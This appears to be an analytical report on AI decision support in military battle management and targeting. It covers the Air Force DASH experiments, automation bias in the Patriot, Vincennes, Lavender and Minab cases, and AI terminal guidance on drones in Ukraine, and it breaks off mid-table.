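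Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes the first DASH sprint. Battle managers from the United States and Canada worked through one scenario with their usual tools as a baseline, then through similar scenarios with the new software. The software recommended possible, permissible and desirable responses to something on the battlefield, from attacking it to rescuing it. Average decision time fell to a seventh, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the same people had already done a similar exercise without the software.

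| Event | What the software did | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | recommended possible actions | decisions seven times faster | errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | matched weapons to targets | seconds, against about 16 minutes | accounts conflict |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | wrote courses of action | under a minute, against about 19 minutes | best tool 97% usable, people 48% |
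| MASH, May 2026 | did all three jobs in sequence | five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's estimate | no figure |

The officers involved gave different accounts of DASH 2. The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the tools answered in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as teams without them, and were as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, was less satisfied. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he told reporters that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI had produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such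 as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He blamed them on the developers having only two weeks, and said that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

Both accounts could be accurate, because "on par" with people is a low standard if people often get it wrong too. According to the official account, one tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90. At 70 per cent, an officer would have to find the roughly three plans in ten that were invalid. Subtle errors take longer to find than absurd ones, so checking would take up part of the time the software saved.

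Even the speed advantage depends on what one counts. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, called the machines' recommendations "16-fold faster". Claude's figures make the software 120 times faster at delivering its whole set of plans, while Breaking Defense used the same figures to compare plans per second and got 400. The larger numbers are less useful than they look because an officer would not review every plan. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds per solution, an officer would need 50 minutes to review those for one problem. In practice he would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so he would depend on its ranking as much as on its plans.

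In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British operators had to draw up complete courses of action, covering routes, fuel, timing, risk and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were usable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were usable.

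In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund himself gave reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and put the operators under pressure. One participant, an airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background and people forgot parts of it, but "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said. The company behind the best tool had also tidied every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them, and a real battle might not allow time for that. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for use.

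The 97 per cent figure therefore comes from one well-prepared tool out of seven, and the 48 per cent figure from people working outside their experience. One operator told Henley that some of the AI's answers were "about 80% solutions". The test was also a lenient check of the weakness Claude had noticed. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

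In May 2026 the Air Force connected the three functions in an experiment called MASH. A captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way but early trends showed a large gain in speed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Accuracy matters more in a chain like this because each tool builds on the output of the one before. If each of three tools gave a usable answer nine times out of ten, and one bad answer spoiled the plan, only 73 per cent of plans would be usable. A person who checked the results between steps could catch some errors but would slow the process.

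Another DASH experiment in July 2026 moved towards the tasks where people should have the advantage. The rules of engagement changed during the scenarios, and Ohlund said the experiments were shifting to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speeds or error rates for this experiment, although these would be more informative than results from another speed test.

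The experiments have also changed how officers describe the human role. Ohlund says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a person in the loop helps to create the decision, while a person on the loop is left with "some final decisions" after the computer has made and ranked all the recommendations. By the usual definitions both are in the loop, since no weapon fires until someone approves. His distinction is still useful because an officer who has worked out a plan knows what he rejected and why, while one who picks from a ranked list may not.

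### When a mixed team does worse than the machine alone

DASH 3's main figures compare software with people. Scharre's 2015 case for centaurs is that the two together beat either alone, and the 97 per cent figure can't show whether that is true. An officer reviewing the best tool's plans might have caught the last few bad ones or rejected good ones.

A team of a person and a machine can do worse than its better member. In an invented example, software sorts 100 vehicles into military and civilian and gets 90 right. An officer overrules it on 20 of them. She corrects 8 of its 10 mistakes, but in the other 12 cases the software was right. The team therefore gets 90 + 8 − 12 = 86 right, fewer than the software alone. When there are only two possible answers, overruling the software helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks. This becomes harder to achieve as the software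 improves, unless she has information that it lacks.

Ryseff writes that people's instincts about working with AI often produce teams that perform worse than the AI would alone. If the same happens in combat, he warns, the Pentagon will have to choose between letting AI act without oversight and giving up an advantage to opponents with fewer scruples. He argues that the Pentagon can avoid this choice with better-designed teams.

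DARPA has funded research on one obvious remedy, having the AI explain its reasoning. But according to Ryseff, experiments have repeatedly found that explanations make people more likely to defer to the AI without making the team more accurate. One reason he gives is that people tend to believe what they hear unless they notice signs of deception, and an AI doesn't show the usual ones. The other is that an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, not how to reach the right one. An officer doesn't need the explanation if she can work out the answer herself, and otherwise she learns mainly that the software seems thorough.

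Ryseff wants soldiers to train with AI often enough to learn where it fails, as they do with human colleagues. In DASH 3, operators came to trust the tools more as they used them, which is encouraging only if they also learned when not to trust them.

He also wants developers to build tools for what people miss. His example is detecting roadside bombs. Badly hidden bombs are the easiest to teach an AI to find, but soldiers can already spot them. If soldiers find 70 out of 100 bombs, a detector that finds 80, including 65 of those 70, brings the team's total to 85. A detector that finds only 25, all among the 30 that soldiers miss, brings it to 95. A buyer who tested the detectors without soldiers would choose the first, even though the second helps the team more.

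The DASH tools and the officers who use them partly complement each other. The software retained information from the briefing that stressed officers forgot, and an experienced officer might notice that a sensor won't work in bad weather. But the officer can catch such a problem only if there is time to look, and in missile defence there may be 12 seconds.

### What happened to centaur chess

People stopped being useful in human-machine chess teams, known as centaurs, even though chess players have far more time to think than a crew under missile attack. In a 2023 debate with Sparrow, transcribed in U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), Scharre said that these teams had for a while been the best chess players but no longer were, because the software had become so good that "the human just gets in the way". He also described Kasparov's new model, the shepherd, in which a person chooses the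 right program for a task and then lets it work.

That removes the example behind much of the early enthusiasm, including Work's story of the two amateurs with three computers. But the chess result may not apply to combat. In chess both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can learn by playing itself millions of times. An air battle between fighters with good sensors has some of these features, but the fight on Ramos's ridge in Khowst had almost none. This suggests that people's contribution will shrink first in fights that engineers can simulate accurately, and last in fights where nobody can predict what will matter.

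Scharre also points out that in chess or the computer game StarCraft 2, an AI has the same pieces or units as its human opponent, so it wins through better information processing and decisions, which armies call command and control. In some computer games, the AI's small units could dodge fire so well that they were almost invincible, and researchers had to slow it down to find out whether it could also plan. It came up with strategies that human players had not thought of, although planning was supposed to be the human's job in a centaur team.

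### Centaurs or minotaurs

Sparrow and Henschke expect that in many future teams, AI will make the decisions and people will carry them out. They think these teams will resemble a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, more than a centaur, which has a human head.

AI and robotics have progressed unevenly, so replacing a planner with software is often easier than replacing a person who carries things. Civilian firms already use software to direct physical work. In Amazon's warehouses, software assigns each item a storage place and shows workers what to fetch and where, and the workers could not find the goods without it. Algorithms give truck drivers their routes and monitor how they drive. A gun crew could work in the same way, with people towing and loading the gun while a computer selects the targets.

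Sparrow and Henschke imagine an infantry squad whose headsets display advice from an AI that combines data from drones, satellites and other soldiers' cameras. The AI has more information than any of the soldiers and is usually right. Its advice gradually acquires "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders", without any general having to order the change. This happens partly because people tend to accept a reliable machine's output without enough checking, and partly because a soldier who ignores good advice endangers her comrades.

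Sparrow and Henschke also see an ethical case for it. Better-informed direction could prevent soldiers from shooting at their own side, and an officer who could have avoided casualties this way would need a good reason for not doing so. Ramos's experience is an example of this kind of error. They also consider the objection that a machine can't respect the people it sends to die, and so treats them as mere tools. They find it hard to state this objection in a way that doesn't also condemn human officers, who already send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes, but they still think something would be wrong with a machine doing so.

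The warehouse comparison is weaker than it looks because Amazon designed its buildings around its software and has no opponent disrupting them. An opponent who knew that a squad followed instructions from its headsets would try to feed the headsets false information. DASH 3 supports Sparrow and Henschke on planning, but the tool that did best relied on people to prepare its data. Sparrow and Henschke base their prediction on trends, without a test of a squad under AI direction.

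Scharre accepted much of the argument when he debated Sparrow. He agreed that machines had progressed faster at office work than at emptying a wastepaper basket. But he replied that societies choose how to use a technology, as the different uses of facial recognition in China and the United States show. He argued that some tasks should go to people or machines, whichever performs better, while others should stay with people even if machines would do them well. He suggested that decisions about the use of force might be among the latter, because they are the essence of the military profession. He also doubted that the change would come quickly, saying in 2023 that American defence leaders talked about AI constantly but spent about 1 per cent of their budget on it.

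Sparrow answered that countries have limited choice in war. If an opponent hands command to AI and starts winning, a country will struggle to refuse to do the same, even if it finds this dehumanising. It could not easily reverse the decision later, because generals who no longer command will lose the skill. But he had also noticed that people were reluctant to act on their own forecasts. He used to ask those who expected machines to outperform people whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, and few said they would. He himself firmly opposed letting a machine decide to start a war.

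The two sides disagree less than their metaphors suggest. Sparrow and Henschke admit that the contrast is overdrawn, since a squad that takes directions from an AI may belong to a company that a human captain commands. They disagree with Scharre most clearly about C-RAM, a radar-guided gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Its operator must authorise each engagement, and Scharre presented it as a model centaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it is already a minotaur, because the operator is unlikely to contradict the machine. The approval requirement doesn't show who is right, but a record of how often operators refused or approved engagements when the machine was wrong would help.

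## How human supervision fails under time pressure

A rule that a person must approve every shot doesn't guarantee that she will refuse the wrong ones. Suppose, in an invented example, that an operator in an air-defence unit watches a screen on which software marks aircraft and missiles, and that the unit can't fire until she presses a button. Her supervision can fail in four ways:

- She accepts a wrong output. The software marks an airliner as a missile, and she approves the shot because the software is usually right, although the speed and height on her screen don't fit a missile.
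- She misses a rare fault during long monitoring. If the software makes one mistake in 5,000 tracks and she sees 480 tracks in a shift, she meets a mistake about once every ten shifts, and by then she may have stopped looking for one.
- She loses track of the situation. Nobody has told her that friendly aircraft are on their way home, so she reads her screen correctly and still draws the wrong conclusion.
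- She has too little time to check. She knows what she would need to look up, but the missile would arrive first.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine produces without enough checking. Its best-known form is accepting a wrong output, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls an error of commission. The paper also describes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because no alarm sounded. In real accidents the two tend to occur together, because a person short of time has more reason to trust the software and less chance to find out what else is going on.

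### A Tornado over Kuwait

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The best public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait began to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a symbol on their screen indicated that it was coming straight at them. The battery queried the aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponder, which should have replied with a code, but got no answer. The track now met all the criteria for a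 hostile missile. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, on an Australian Army website, puts three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. The two figures need not conflict, since the longer one would include the interceptor's flight.

The board found a separate reason for almost every step. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not show up in the cockpit. The battery could not check for the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used because it did not have those codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the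 United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The crew followed their rules. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have saved the two airmen. But the crew could not know that, and if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed them.

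*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, said the transponder failure had led to the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The RAF board listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors, alongside Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement and training. The difference affects the remedy, because a better transponder would not make the next crew less ready to believe a wrong symbol.

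### Two batteries and a command centre

In the second case, on 2 April 2003, two Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the events, based on Central Command's summary. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at itself and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile. The command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

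Three groups of people therefore checked this track, whereas only one crew had checked the Tornado's, and the extra checks made the mistake harder to stop. The summary does not explain why they mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reports the finding that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the summary gives no details, and Central Command disciplined nobody.

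### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, looked for causes common to the incidents and found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack. In 2003 the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

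A system can be very accurate and still dangerous when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Patriot units fired at two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But they carried out only 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their targets were friendly. A crew that knew only the first figure would have good reason to trust the symbol on the screen. To judge how far to trust it, they would also have needed to know how few missiles and how many friendly aircraft were in the sky.

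According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Patriot operators could not question the sensors once the assumptions behind the automation were no longer true. The engineering psychologist Hawley (2017), who led the Army's work on making Patriot operators more vigilant after the shootdowns, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

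The evidence on long periods of monitoring is thinner. Neither inquiry blamed tired or inattentive Patriot operators. The nearest example is the Tornado's navigator, who checked the transponder's switches at the right times but had no sign that it had stopped working. More attention would not have helped him without a warning light or a test signal from the ground. The RAF later adopted the recommendations for both a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of each aircraft's reply after take-off.

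### The Vincennes and the opposite mistake

An earlier accident suggests that giving operators more control over Patriot, as the Defense Science Board wanted, would not be enough. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. The ship's recordings also showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

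The Patriot crews believed a wrong output, while the Vincennes crew disbelieved data that was largely correct. Crews need to know when their computer is likely to be right, because an order to trust computers less might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner, and an order to trust them more would have had the reverse effect.

Blaming either crew may also miss decisions others made years earlier. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that in both cases, choices by senior procurement officials and contractors about how to develop the software were central to the risk of an accident. He traces the Patriot malfunction to a disconnect between the contractors who wrote the software and the soldiers who used it. He accepts that human error played a part, but on his account, a crew's mistake in the last minute can result from a screen or a set of criteria the crew had no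 chance to change.

### Measuring how people use a machine's advice

Accidents can't show how often supervision fails, because nobody investigates the cases in which it worked. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tried to measure that rate with an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had to identify ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture hidden.

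In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answers. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was described as having "extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing", and whether the advice was correct. This produced eight kinds of advice, and in a ninth condition participants received none. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the task was harder, and less often when they had done well in practice. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for an AI when it was described as still in testing.

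Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how people's background in AI affected this. They expected people who know nothing about AI to avoid it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to fall in between. The probability of switching after AI advice did rise and then fall:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
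| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern is consistent, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks because the figures include cases where the advice was right and changing an answer was not a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The experiment also did not assign participants their level of AI knowledge, so those who knew the most may have differed in other ways.

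In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were similar in age and had been to university. This time they counted mistakes, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could see the right answer for themselves. The cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and about 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and AI background.

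The West Point cadets were less than half as likely to follow the AI into a mistake. Kahn and colleagues lean towards crediting their training but admit that they can't prove it. Other differences could also explain the gap. West Point selects its students, the cadets were much better at the task to begin with (77 per cent right in practice, against 52), and ChatGPT became famous between the two surveys. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute questionnaire for a small amount of course credit, not making decisions in combat.

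Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that rejecting good advice is more common than accepting bad advice. The true rate of rejection could be far lower, because the published total of 516 rounds seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to change anything. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

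The Air Force's DASH experiments would be a more realistic setting for studying this because they use working battle managers, but their published results cover speed and plan quality, not how often officers accepted a wrong plan. That rate is worth measuring because, in an older review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If that holds for battle managers, they will catch a smaller share of their tools' mistakes as the tools improve.

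### Target lists that outrun the checkers

In missile defence, physics limits the time for a check, while in planned strikes the limit comes from the number of targets. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and ten analysts are on duty at all times. That provides 240 working hours a day, or a little over 14 minutes per target. If the software proposes 10,000, the analysts have less than a minute and a half for each, even though none of the targets is moving.

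Israel's war in Gaza brought this problem to wide attention. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked large numbers of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the officers had sometimes spent only seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently.

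Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that checks took only seconds was probably wrong. They attribute Lavender's results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. That would shift responsibility to the commanders, but the danger would remain. If, to use invented figures, a commander accepts names that are 80 per cent likely to be right, about 200 people on a list of 1,000 will be wrongly listed, and a conscientious analyst who applies the commander's standard will pass most of them. The public evidence doesn't settle how long the checks took, and the officers and the army both had reasons to describe them as they did.

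The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for targeting staff. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which an Army corps using Maven with 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Much of that saving came from automating work such as searching through images. But if a cell with a hundredth of the staff handles the same number of targets, each target gets about a hundredth of the human attention.

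### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, puts the toll at 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about its findings comes from officials who described them to Bloomberg.

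The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* traces the mistake to years before the war. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, and some of these changes went back almost a decade. An analyst noticed them in 2019 but, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* also reports, the analyst's note went into a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

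The war then put pressure on the people who might have caught the error. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the staff who worked on protecting civilians had been reduced. Some Central Command personnel also relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

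The claims about AI's part in the strike differ greatly in how well anyone has established them:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| US forces used AI to process data in the campaign, and people made the final decisions | public statement by Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper |
| Maven was generating and ranking targets | press reporting in March 2026 |
| Staff relied on Maven to notice outdated intelligence | officials describing the unpublished investigation |
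| Palantir's software was at fault | Palantir denies it and says there is no evidence |
| An AI system chose the school by itself | no available reporting establishes this |

If the officials are right, the Minab strike was largely an error of omission: staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, although Palantir says that finding deficiencies in the intelligence was not its responsibility. The error did not require anyone to believe a wrong recommendation over the evidence in front of them. After the strike, Palantir built tools to look for such inconsistencies, according to a source who spoke to Bloomberg.

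A person had checked the site properly in 2019, but the result never reached the people choosing targets. A force without AI could have made the same mistake from the same database. AI most likely contributed by increasing the pace of targeting, which left people less time to look at a recent image of the site, which had a playground. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike. The mission's report is not binding, and the United States denies the claims, according to Outlook India.

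### What the remedies can do

Training is the remedy with the best experimental support, though that support is indirect. The West Point results fit the idea that education about AI reduces automation bias, but they don't prove it. The Patriot case suggests that the content of the training matters too. The RAF board considered the crew fully trained, but they had practised shooting at missiles without practising how to recognise a friendly aircraft that looked like a missile. An exercise in which the software is sometimes wrong, without warning, would be closer to what they faced.

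Displaying the software's uncertainty can help people who know how to use that information. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 per cent against 4.6), while comparable civilians made almost no distinction. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets responded sensibly to a worthless label, and a misleading confidence score on a real weapon would affect a well-trained crew in the same way. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces also contribute to automation bias, even among highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends keeping their design consistent from one upgrade to the next.

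A second check is valuable only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose each of two batteries mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misidentify the same aircraft one time in a million. If they use the same criteria and the same kind of radar, they will usually misidentify the same aircraft, and the rate of shared mistakes will stay close to one in 1,000. Near Karbala, the extra reports raised confidence without adding information. For Minab, a useful second check would have been a fresh satellite image or a civilian map rather than another officer reading the same database entry.

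Nobody has run an experiment on the effect of approving fewer targets, but cutting the list from 1,000 to 200 would give the ten analysts 72 minutes per target instead of 14. It would also slow the opening assault, giving the enemy time to move or shoot back. Missile defenders don't have this option, since the attacker decides how many missiles to fire. Before the fighting starts, though, they can narrow what the software may treat as hostile, as the RAF board thought Patriot's operators should have done for Iraq.

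The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to go further and require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. It argues that supervision without a few seconds to think becomes rubber-stamping. That is plausible for a drone in its final dive, but a five-second minimum would have changed nothing in the cases above. The Patriot crew had a minute, and the staff who prepared the Minab strike had far longer. They lacked a reason to doubt the information they had and another source to check it against.

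### When the approver adds nothing

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) goes further, arguing that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Kahn points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots, who are still responsible for the aircraft, to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the computer handles the launch better and a pilot who intervenes is more likely to cause a crash.

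Her example is a good reason not to insist on human control everywhere, but target lists vary, unlike catapult launches. A better test for weapons is whether the approver rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones. In an invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. One officer rejects 2 per cent of the wrong targets and 2 per cent of the right ones, so she stops 1 mistake and 19 legitimate strikes. A clerk who rejected every fiftieth target without looking would do equally well. Another officer also stops 19 legitimate strikes but catches 30 of the 50 mistakes. Under the law or a policy document, both officers would count as being in the loop.

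A force can test whether an officer catches the software's mistakes by slipping known false targets into exercises and counting how many she refuses. The result will depend as much on her working conditions as on her ability. She needs information that the software did not use, enough time to examine it, and commanders who don't punish her for refusing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, but they had little outside information and their doctrine was to fire early, so their approval added very little. An officer in that position can still be held responsible afterwards, which may be useful to a court. But she delays the force by however long she takes to approve, and an opponent who removes that step loses almost no accuracy.

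## How much autonomy Russia, Ukraine and China use in practice

Drone pilots in Ukraine usually hand the final part of an attack to software because their radio link is about to fail, not because they are too slow. Most of the AI in use there solves this problem and leaves the choice of target to a person. A smaller number of drones also appear to choose their own targets. The evidence for these ranges from captured hardware to a single manufacturer's claim.

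### Why the radio link fails near the target

A remotely piloted drone depends on two radio signals, the pilot's commands and the video that comes back. A jammer drowns one of them in noise on the same frequency. Defenders tend to put jammers beside whatever they want to protect, so an attacking drone flies away from its pilot and towards the jammer. If both transmit with equal power and nothing blocks either signal, the drone receives them in this proportion:

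*jammer's strength / pilot's strength = (distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²*

Suppose a pilot is 10 km from a tank that carries a jammer. Halfway to the tank, her drone receives both signals equally strongly. One kilometre from the tank, the jammer's signal is 81 times stronger than the pilot's, and at 100 metres it is about 9,800 times stronger. Real links can cope with some noise, for example by hopping between frequencies, but the pilot's disadvantage grows fastest when she needs to steer most precisely. Hills and buildings can also block her signal as the drone descends.

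Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer affects and which keeps a person in control until impact. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that the cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosives and limits how long the drone can fly. Russia has also reportedly put Starlink satellite terminals on a reconnaissance version of one cheap drone. Autonomy software on a small chip is lighter than a cable and emits no signal, so it is often the more attractive choice for a drone that will fly only once.

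### How terminal guidance works

Once the pilot marks a target in the video, the terminal guidance software records what that patch of the image looks like. Many times a second, it searches for the patch in a new frame, measures how far it has drifted from the centre of the picture, and steers the drone to bring it back. This keeps the drone pointed at the target even if the target moves.

Russia's Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, uses basic tracking software. According to CSIS, the software follows a moving object that stands out from the background and does not classify it as a tank or a truck. This keeps the computing simple but leaves the person who marked the target as the only safeguard against hitting the wrong thing. If smoke briefly hides a truck and a bus drives out of the smoke, this kind of tracker could follow the bus.

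Tracking can also fail. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, lists sensor faults in bad weather, camouflage and fast-moving targets among the problems. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* said the drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks.

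Ukrainian recognition software used to lock on from about 300 metres. By the time of the interviews, its range was 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. A longer lock-on range helps against jamming, but more time passes between the human decision and the drone's arrival. At an illustrative 30 metres per second, a drone needs 10 seconds to cover 300 metres and 33 seconds to cover a kilometre. If the link fails just after lock-on at one kilometre, nobody can call off the attack for those 33 seconds, and a pedestrian can walk about 45 metres in that time.

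Manufacturers' claims about such systems need checking. ZALA Aero, which builds Russia's more expensive Lancet attack drone, has claimed hits on fast targets such as Ukrainian naval drones. CSIS describes upgrades that reportedly let the Lancet aim for a vehicle's weak points, and one Lancet operator said he can switch on an AI feature in the final approach that "takes over and does the job". But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one attack on a naval drone told CSIS that the flight path looked as if a person was steering.

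The simple version has spread furthest. All Molniyas now in mass production have basic AI functions. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, against roughly 400 Lancets. The first Molniyas cost about $300 each, compared with around $50,000 for a Lancet. Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. That goal would have meant about a million drones, but it doesn't show how many were delivered.

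### What the hit rates can show

CSIS's Ukrainian study, the source of the best-known figures, reports that autonomous navigation in the last part of a drone's flight raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. In an October commentary for the US Army War College's online journal, Kirichenko (2025) gave a much higher starting point, writing that AI had raised accuracy from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent.

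| Source | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance | Improvement |
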